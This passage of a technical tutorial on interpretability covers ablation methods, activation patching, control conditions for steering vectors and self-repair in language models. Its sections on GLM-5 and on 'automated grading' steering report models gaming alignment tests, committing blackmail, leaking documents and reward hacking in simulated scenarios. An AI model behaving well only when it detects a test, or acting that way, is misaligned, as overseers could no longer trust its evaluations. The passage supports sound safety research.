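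*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but these were a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts suggest that a handful of neurons is unlikely to account for a large model's behaviour, though they don't test whether each neuron has one job. Another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), argues that the choice of prompts matters, because a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may behave differently in the unusual situations that concern safety researchers.

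On balance, the 2026 results make neurons a reasonable unit to ablate again, and extracting them requires no second model. Superposition in the residual stream remains a problem, however. Neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions, so the vectors they add to it must overlap even if every neuron has exactly one meaning. Ablating a direction in the stream will therefore usually remove a little of many neurons' contributions.

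### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

The effect of an ablation depends on the replacement value as well as on the part removed. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is harm caused by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or can conflict with what other components carry and produce activity unlike anything in training. Researchers who want to know what a component contributes are interested in deletion, but the damage they measure includes both.

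Let $A(x)$ be the component's normal output on prompt $x$, and let $M_A(x, a)$ be the model's output on $x$ when the experimenter sets that component's output to $a$. The common methods differ only in the choice of $a$. In the table, $X'$ is a prompt drawn at random from the dataset, independently of $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset.

| Method | Replacement $a$ | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
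| Zero | $0$ | Zero may be far from any normal output, so the component looks too important |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | Keeps whatever the component does on every prompt; the average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | Inserts details of an unrelated prompt |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is a matched prompt | Keeps some information about $x$, so the component may look less important |
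| Optimal | $a^*$, the constant that does least damage | May bring into use routes that the model doesn't normally use |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero has no special meaning for most activations, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If a head's output usually lies near 10, a sudden zero is a strong and unusual signal. Models trained with dropout, which randomly switches off components during training, are an exception because they have learned to treat zero as missing information.

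Mean ablation avoids that disruption, and researchers have used it on many kinds of component, including neurons linked to a model's awareness of being tested. The result depends heavily on the dataset used to compute the mean. If every prompt is a positive review, the mean carries positive sentiment and the ablation leaves that sentiment in place, so the component will look irrelevant to sentiment even if it isn't. Resampling from the same reviews has the same flaw. The dataset should therefore vary in the property under study.

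Resample ablation inserts a value that the component produced on another prompt, whereas mean ablation may insert one that it never produces. For example, a head that outputs 1 and −1 equally often has a mean of 0. However, because the resampled value comes from another prompt, it may distort the later layers' computation in a specific way. Results also vary from draw to draw, so the experimenter has to average over many.

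For optimal ablation, Li and Janson choose the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between two sets of predictions and $M(X)$ is the intact model's output. No method that ignores the prompt can do less damage. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, and random resampling amounts to an average over many constants, which cannot be lower than the best of them. Any extra damage from those methods must therefore be spoofing.

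There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers find it by training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation prompts does not improve.

Li and Janson compared the methods on a task in which GPT-2 small should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median head or MLP layer, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0 per cent of that under mean ablation and 17.7 per cent of that under resampling. So for a typical component, about 89 per cent of the damage under zero ablation came from inserting the zero.

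The methods also ranked the components' importance differently. Counterfactual ablation is a useful reference because replacing the names with other names changes little else in the sentence. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.825 with mean ablation and only 0.590 with zero ablation. But counterfactual ablation needs prompts that can be matched word for word, and it isn't obvious how to match an open-ended request.

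Optimal ablation has weaknesses too. Li and Janson accept that it doesn't remove all spoofing, since every possible value of some components may convey some information. They also accept that it may use mechanisms the model had not been using for the task, though they think this is unlikely for complex tasks. The constant can also encode facts about the dataset. If most of the reviews are positive, the best constant may push the model towards a positive verdict, and the component will look less important than it is.

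For isolation studies, replacing a component's activation with its mean over a varied dataset is a reasonable default, with optimal ablation as a check. If a component seems essential under zero ablation but hardly matters under the other two methods, the most likely explanation is that setting the activation to zero disrupted the model.

### A worked example with a sentiment direction

The arithmetic of removing a direction is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that a model's activation at some token has just three numbers, $x = (2, 1, 3)$, and that sentiment varies along the direction $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. The amount of sentiment in $x$ is its projection onto $r$:

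$$r \cdot x = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 = 2.0 .$$

To ablate the direction, the experimenter changes this amount to some fixed value $m$ and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x - m)\, r .$$

Zero ablation sets $m = 0$ and gives $x' = (2, 1, 3) - 2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, -0.6, 3)$. If the average projection over a varied set of reviews is 1.5, mean ablation sets $m = 1.5$ and gives $x' = (2, 1, 3) - 0.5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.7, 0.6, 3)$. Both methods make the sentiment reading the same for every review, so later layers can no longer use it to tell a good review from a bad one. Zero ablation moves this vector four times as far as mean ablation does.

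Now suppose that later layers read a second property, such as how formal the text is, along the direction $s = (1, 0, 0)$. Before the ablation the formality reading is 2. After zero ablation it is 0.8, although nobody aimed at formality. The general rule is

$$s \cdot x - s \cdot x' = (r \cdot x - m)\,(r \cdot s),$$

and since both directions have length 1, $r \cdot s$ is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. The reading falls by $2.0 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. This is entanglement in its simplest form. The two properties share part of a direction, so removing one changes the reading of the other in proportion to the overlap. A property that later layers read along $(0, 0, 1)$ has a cosine of 0 with sentiment, and its reading stays at 3.

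Under mean ablation, the formality reading falls only from 2 to 1.7. Zero ablation lowers the average over all the reviews by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, but mean ablation leaves that average unchanged because it raises the reading on some reviews and lowers it on others. An experimenter who used mean ablation and compared only average formality would therefore miss the entanglement, which would show up in a prompt-by-prompt comparison of the scores.

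A cosine of 0.6 would be remarkable for two unrelated directions in a real model. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2. That is small, but removing a projection of 2.0 along one direction would still shift the projection along the other by 0.2. Whether that shift alters behaviour depends on how later layers use the projection, so experimenters compare the effect of removing the chosen direction with the effect of removing random ones.

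### Activation patching, necessity and sufficiency

Besides ablating a component, researchers can add information and see whether a behaviour returns, using a technique called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's activation with the saved one from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that activation carried enough information about the landmark to change the answer.

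To score partial success, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference. A logit is the score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Writing $LD$ for the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", the patching effect is

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer. This measure can also reveal components that work against the right answer, which a measure based on probability may overlook.

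The experimenter can also copy in the other direction, putting an activation from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run to see whether the model stops answering "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and call the reverse, which restores the behaviour, denoising. Like ablation, noising tests whether the original activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. A component can pass either test and fail the other.

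Suppose that component C gives the right answer only if A and B both supply the right information. Removing either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one doesn't fix the behaviour, because the other is still wrong, so denoising finds neither. Now suppose that C needs only one of them. Restoring either is enough, so denoising finds both, but removing one changes nothing while the other still works, so noising finds neither. A researcher who ran only ablations on this circuit could easily conclude that neither A nor B contributes to the behaviour. Real models contain backup heads that act in roughly this way.

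Sufficiency is also easy to overstate. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's saved activation alone is sufficient to bring back the answer, but the neuron needed the head's output to produce that activation.

Unlike zero or mean ablation, patching lets researchers choose which property to change by choosing the prompts. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from "The Louvre is in" to find components that handle the landmark, and from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find those that handle the language. Zeroing the same activations would mix these effects together. But patching won't identify components that treat both prompts alike, even if they are essential. For example,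 comparing two landmarks doesn't reveal how the model determines that the answer should be a place.

How the prompt is corrupted also matters. Some earlier work added random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name instead of substituting another landmark. Zhang and Nanda repeated such an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the effect of MLP layers around layer 16, two to five times as high as the barely noticeable peak from substituting names. In the task with Mary and John, noise also made one early head appear to harm performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms by giving its layers inputs unlike those in training. Their evidence is tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer natural substitutions.

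Even a careful patch measures a component's effect while the rest of the model is in one particular state. Suppose patching a late head raises the logit difference by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask whether the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head also changed. Patching one head at a time generally cannot answer this. Patching the earlier head causes the later one to recompute its output, while patching the later head leaves the earlier one's output unchanged. Neither experiment covers the cases in which the earlier head has changed and the experimenter also controls the later one.

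Kadu and colleagues found that, in 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they had predicted between two components was more than ten times as visible when they patched both at once. They then ran the missing cases for two connected heads in the Mary and John task. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run, and a repetition on 24 new prompts gave a similar result. For this pair, at least, measuring the later head alone gave a good estimate of its effect when the earlier head was also changed. They treat the result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

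## Using control conditions to show that an effect is specific

If ablating part of a model lowers a test score, that part had some effect on the score, but ablating other parts might have lowered it just as much. Researchers test this with control conditions, which are interventions that resemble the main one in everything except the feature under study. Each kind of control rules out a different alternative explanation, and some rule out less than they appear to.

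### What each control rules out

Suppose removing 200 neurons from layer 20 lowers a model's biology score by 12 points. Removing any 200 neurons from that layer might do the same. To check, the experimenter removes many random sets of 200 neurons from layer 20. The sets are the same size as the original because larger removals tend to do more damage, and they come from the same layer because removing the same number of neurons may do more harm at one depth than at another.

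Even then, a random set of neurons may be too weak a control. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations did little harm. A random set may therefore consist mostly of neurons that were barely active on the biology questions. A fairer control uses neurons about as active on those questions as the chosen ones.

For a steering vector or an ablated direction, the usual control is a random direction of equal size, which tests whether any change of that size would alter the behaviour. A stricter control uses directions for unrelated concepts, built the same way as the main vector but from sentences that differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of a car. These directions come from real differences in the model's activity, so they are more likely than random ones to affect later layers. If they change the behaviour too, the concept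 in the main vector may not be the cause.

Researchers use general-ability tests to check whether an ablation has damaged the model broadly. A model that can no longer follow instructions may stop doing something harmful only because it can't do anything complicated. Steady scores in mathematics and reading make that explanation less likely, but short exam questions may not reveal damage that appears only in long, multi-step tasks.

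### When random directions are too easy or too hard to beat

In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much the choice of random direction matters. They compared 960 random vectors with a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They computed that vector as the average difference between activations on paired examples.

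Giving all the vectors the same length would not have made the comparison fair, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Luo and colleagues instead scaled each vector until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral prompts by about the same amount:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{N}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{v}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

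Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neutral prompts, $p$ and $p_v$ are the predictions of the intact and steered models, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They kept $\kappa$ between 0.09 and 0.11 for every vector and never used the sycophancy scores to choose the scale.

Luo and colleagues used three families of random vectors, with 320 in each. Vectors in the first family could point in any direction. Those in the second were random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations varied most. For the third, the researchers kept the original pairs but chose at random which member of each pair counted as positive, then averaged the differences as before. The real vector had an average effect of 4.23.

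| Random vectors | 95th percentile of their effects | Number above 4.23 | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Mixtures of eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Original pairs with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector looks exceptional compared with vectors that could point in any direction. It also outperforms mixtures of the main directions, but by much less. In the comparison with the random-sign vectors, it narrowly missed the threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance.

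That near miss is hard to interpret. All four vectors that beat the real one had a cosine above 0.80 with it, so they were close to being copies. Random signs don't necessarily remove the concept. If every pair differs along much the same line, adding some differences and subtracting others still gives a vector on that line, pointing one way or the other. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the cosine is roughly

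$$A = \frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i (d_i \cdot u)^2}}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i \|d_i\|^2}},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ is the real vector scaled to length 1. The number of pairs cancels out of this approximation, so collecting more of them doesn't solve the problem. For this vector, $A$ was 0.606 and the measured value 0.577. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines between the control vectors and the real one, which takes one line of linear algebra.

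They also checked individual questions as well as the average. On seven of the 128 test questions, the vector moved the score by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction, and on this measure it failed against all three families. To check that a vector could pass their full test, they ran it on one that makes a model continue English text in French. That vector passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Without such a positive control, a failure might just mean that the test was too strict.

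### The GLM-5 replication

Unrelated concepts were more problematic as controls in a study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic had steered Claude Opus 4.6 against this recognition and found that random controls had "substantially smaller effects", according to its system card, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. In 2026, Thomas Read and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the approach on GLM-5, a large model with public weights, and published the results on the forum LessWrong as *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*.

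An AI-generated news article by Smith, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes the experiment. The team used a simulated scenario in which the model could commit blackmail. They built vectors from pairs of texts, one describing an evaluation and the other describing real deployment, and added the vectors at all layers at once, as Anthropic had done. For controls, they used pairs unrelated to testing or safety, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence about the top shelf.

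The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as one of the vectors meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model often stated that it was being evaluated, and it did not blackmail anyone.

General damage to the model probably doesn't explain this, since damage would more likely shift behaviour the same way whichever sign the vector had. The team also monitored performance on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and BFCL, a test of using software functions, to check that steering wasn't badly degrading the model. One possibility is that the difference between the two shelf sentences overlaps with directions that affect behaviour in the blackmail scenario, and that these overlaps add up because every layer is steered at once. Another is that the model's decision in this scenario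 is so finely balanced that many different vectors could change it. The published effects don't distinguish between these explanations.

The effects also did not grow steadily with steering strength. Blackmail could become more common as the strength rose and then less common again, or the reverse, so a comparison at a single strength might favour either vector. One vector could also make GLM-5 mention evaluation less often and make misbehaviour rarer in the runs where the model didn't mention evaluation. If the vector had only removed a belief that was restraining the model, misbehaviour should have become more common.

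Read and colleagues still think that Anthropic's experiments are probably revealing real evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test. But they want more work before anyone relies on the results, and advise caution about safety claims based on steering. Their position is consistent, because a large effect in the control means that the size of the main effect is not evidence for the proposed cause, but doesn't show that the main effect is spurious. They had also separately reported signs that GLM-5 games alignment tests, so the case for gaming doesn't depend on steering alone.

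They also tried vectors meant to change the purpose the model attributes to a test, such as measuring safety or capability. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as suppressing awareness. The bookshelf result also applies to these vectors, so they need the same controls.

Anthropic's random controls and the bookshelf vector may differ in the same way as the families of vectors that Luo and colleagues tested. In that study, vectors drawn from the model's main directions of activity had considerably larger effects than vectors that could point anywhere. The bookshelf vector is a difference between two real sentences, so it probably resembles those from the main directions. The two teams also tested different models, which alone could explain the discrepancy.

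### Steering towards automated grading

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, an early research update from 2026, used 270 pairs of prompts in which one version said a script would check the answer and the other said a human would evaluate it. It averaged the differences in activations between the two versions to get a vector, then added that vector to one layer of Qwen3.6-27B.

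Steering towards the automated grader made the model more willing to let a person die in one simulation and to leak company documents in another. It also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Steering towards the human grader had the opposite effects. The researchers suggest that the model has different personas for different contexts, including a more ruthless one for tasks that a program will grade. Other results fit this explanation less well. In a text adventure game, steering towards the automated grader increased killing but reduced deception. It didn't clearly affect refusals, and on one test of cheating at programming tasks, steering towards the human grader produced more cheating.

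A reader pointed out in the comments that the prompts changed both who would grade the answer and whether the grader would reward exact correctness or overall quality. The reader wrote prompts for all four combinations to separate the two contrasts. The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the grader contrast and 0.76 with the correctness contrast, so it represented both about equally. Its cosine similarity with a contrast between ruthless and ethical behaviour was 0.02, so the vector probably did not simply encode bad conduct.

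The reader then removed the overlap between the two contrasts and steered with each separately, using one vector of random Gaussian numbers with the same length as the original as a control. The table shows each result with the vector added at strength 0.3 minus the result with it subtracted at the same strength. The reward-hacking gap is in points on its own scale, and the other columns are in percentage points.

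| Vector | Death scenario | Leaking scenario | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +70 | +58 | +27 | −8.5 |
| Grader only | +42 | +8 | +22 | −4.4 |
| Correctness only | +70 | +54 | +5 | −3.8 |
| Gaussian | −18 | −46 | −3 | +0.4 |

The Gaussian control vector barely affected TruthfulQA or reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score at the expense of doing the task well, while the original vector had a much larger effect on both. But the original vector changed the rate of leaking by 58 percentage points, and the Gaussian vector changed it by 46 in the opposite direction. This difference in direction doesn't show that the original vector's effect is specific, because the sign of a random vector is arbitrary and reversing it would have produced a change like the original's. With only one random vector, we can't tell whether 46 points is typical.

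In the same discussion, the researchers reported their own control, a vector built from the difference between prompts that don't mention grading and prompts that announce a human grader. Steering away from the human grader along this vector did not make the model behave worse in the simulated scenarios. They concluded that the worse behavior in those scenarios came mainly from steering towards an automated grader. Another reader asked for controls built from unrelated contrasts, such as top versus bottom shelf, and the researchers agreed that the study needed them.

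### The subspace patching illusion

Random vectors can't reveal every kind of false positive. Researchers may search for a direction that changes the answer and then mistake that change for evidence that the model uses the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that activation patching along such a direction can change the answer through a pathway the model had not been using.

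In a simple example, a layer's activation has two numbers. It is $(4, 0)$ for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and $(0, 0)$ for "The Colosseum is in". The first number differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, so Makelov and colleagues would call its direction disconnected. The second number does affect later layers but is the same for both prompts, which makes its direction dormant. Patching either number alone from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run does not change the answer.

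Now patch along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations differ along this line by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2).$$

The second number is now 2, a value that neither prompt produces, and later layers respond to it. The model's answer may change to "Paris" even though the layer's information about the landmark never reaches the output in normal use. Makelov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the most effective illusory patch gives the two directions equal weight, as this one does.

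Disconnected directions are easy to find in a real MLP. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on what it writes to the stream. In one of Makelov and colleagues' tests, patching a single learned direction in an MLP layer changed their measure of the answer by 46.7 per cent, while patching the layer's whole activation changed it by −8 per cent, which is the wrong way.

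Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to how that team had trained and evaluated the directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a rule that covers this case and many others. If an experimenter splits an activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the example, the other diagonal adds $(2, -2)$, which lowers the second number by as much as $v$ raises it. The two parts add up to the whole patch, $(4, 0)$, which has no effect.

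Tanyel and Ayvaz are mainly concerned with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer. On the CausalGym benchmark, its score is typically two to three times that of patching the whole state. The usual training objective rewards a larger effect, so training favours directions that leave out whatever counteracts the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the entire input instead of the largest possible effect. In fourteen models, this brought the effect of the learned direction at the model's final state close to that target.

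Patching the whole activation is a useful control for any learned direction because it involves no training. If patching the direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, the result may be an illusion, but the model may also contain components that really do work against the right answer. Patching the remaining parts of the activation separately can show which ones counteract the direction's effect and whether they are active on ordinary prompts.

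### Reporting the effect

A result is easiest to judge next to the full spread of its controls. Suppose that the 200 biology neurons lower the biology score by 12 points, and that 499 matched random sets lower it by 2 points on average with a standard deviation of 2.5. The effect is then four standard deviations above the average control. If $k$ of $B$ controls do at least as much as the real intervention, the usual p-value is

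$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1},$$

which is 0.002 here if none of the 499 does. For steering vectors with an arbitrary sign, the comparison should use the size of the change in either direction. The same controls should also appear for neighbouring abilities. If the biology neurons lower the history score by 2.5 points and random sets lower it by 2, the damage is largely confined to biology.

The formula also shows how many controls a study needs. With 100 random vectors, $p$ cannot fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099. Luo and colleagues compared their vector with three families and corrected for having three chances of a false positive, which raises that minimum to about 0.03. Their threshold was 0.01, which 100 vectors per family could not have met, and they used 320.

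Interventions with an adjustable strength need a dose curve that shows the target behaviour and general ability at several strengths in both directions. If general ability starts to fall at the same strength at which the target behaviour changes, the change may be due to general damage to the model. An effect that reverses between strengths, as some did in GLM-5, should not be summarised by its value at the most favourable strength. A smooth curve doesn't prove that an effect is specific, because a random vector can produce one as well as a well-chosen vector can. In the automated-grading comment, the Gaussian vector produced leaking rates of 0.94, 0.78, 0.62 and 0.48 at strengths of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3.

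Where possible, a study should also look for a double dissociation. The two separated contrasts in that comment come close to one. At strength 0.3, the grader contrast changed the reward-hacking gap by 22 points and the leaking rate by 8 percentage points, while the correctness contrast changed them by 5 and 54. The Gaussian vector changed the reward-hacking gap by only 3 points, which supports the reward-hacking half of the dissociation. The evidence for the leaking half is weaker, because the Gaussian vector changed the leaking rate by 46 percentage points. At strength 0.1, the correctness contrast differed more from the Gaussian vector, changing the leaking rate by 42 percentage points against 16. Testing a few hundred random vectors at each strength would show whether that difference is unusual.

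## Finding backup components and interactions

A model may use a part even if ablating it has no effect. Another part may do the same work at the same time, or may start doing it once the first part is gone. Researchers call it self-repair when later components take over some of an ablated component's work.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object task

The best-known example comes from the Mary and John task, also called the indirect-object task, in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which "John" appears twice and the answer is "Mary". The paper traced the model's behaviour to 26 attention heads that form a circuit, a connected set of components that performs a task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use that information to direct attention away from "John". Three heads, called name movers, then copy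 the remaining name to the output.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found all at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5 per cent, even though these heads normally write the answer. They then searched the ablated model and found other heads that were now writing the name. They called the eight strongest backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behaved much like name movers, and the other four behaved in various other ways, such as copying both names equally.

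Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured how much the backups compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' own contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups' response helped preserve the answer.

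### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is the fall in that logit when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

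When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, later layers compensated. Attention layer 20 contributed more, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, these two responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in that logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models develop backups because of dropout during training, but this model was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

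Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

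Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a head made the model predict the right word more strongly. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all self-repair, and they identified two that contribute to it.

One is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains grows:

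$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}} .$$

If the logit is 10, the head supplied 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the change is $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$ instead of $-0.5$, even though no other component has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate, only as a rough guide, that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across many layers. Normalisation doesn't explain the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, those heads' importance still grew about 80 per cent as much.

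In the other mechanism, anti-erasure, neurons normally cancel part of what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

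### Newer explanations of self-repair

Anti-erasure can occur without a backup component that activates only after a failure. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) extend this idea to self-repair in general, arguing that the compensating components respond to the ablated part all the time, even before the ablation. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the effect on the verdict.

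They varied the core's signal using a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the core has its normal activation, at $-1$ it has its activation for the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. A component that switched on only after a failure would contribute a constant amount at first and then suddenly more. Ahmad and colleagues instead found that many components' contributions to the verdict followed a straight line,

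$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope contributes more as the core's signal weakens, so it looks like a backup in an ablation experiment. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

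This evidence covers only one main task, scored at a single token, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity. Their account is also closer to the older one than it first appears, because a head can help the answer in the intact model and still have a negative slope, as long as it helps more when the signal weakens. Gong and colleagues found that the backups responded more strongly when more of the name movers were removed, which fits a gradual response better than a switch.

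Ablation can strengthen backup heads and weaken suppressing heads in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As the removals continued, the backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing the answer almost stopped suppressing it.

Some opposition between components is part of a model's normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern develops during pretraining. A layer corrects more when the previous layer has written more, so removing a layer's output would remove some of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 doesn't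 show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers.

Under each of these explanations for why a model compensates, the effect of removing one part includes the response of the other parts. Measuring that response requires removing more than one part.

### The two-by-two design

The simplest such experiment tests a model in four states. Suppose that its accuracy on a set of biology questions is as follows.

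| | B present | B removed |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 90% | 87% |
| A removed | 88% | 30% |

Removing A alone costs 2 points and removing B alone costs 3, so if the effects simply added up, removing both would leave 85 per cent. The interaction is the difference between the actual result and this prediction. Writing $Y$ for accuracy, with the removed parts as a subscript,

$$I = Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y_0 = 30 - 88 - 87 + 90 = -55 \text{ points}.$$

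The model loses 60 points when both parts are removed, but an experimenter who tested only single ablations would conclude that neither part matters much. We would expect a large negative interaction like this if each part can do the other's work. It could also arise if the model tolerates a small amount of damage anywhere but not a larger amount. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can remove A together with random parts matched to B. If accuracy stays near 88 per cent, the interaction is specific to A and B.

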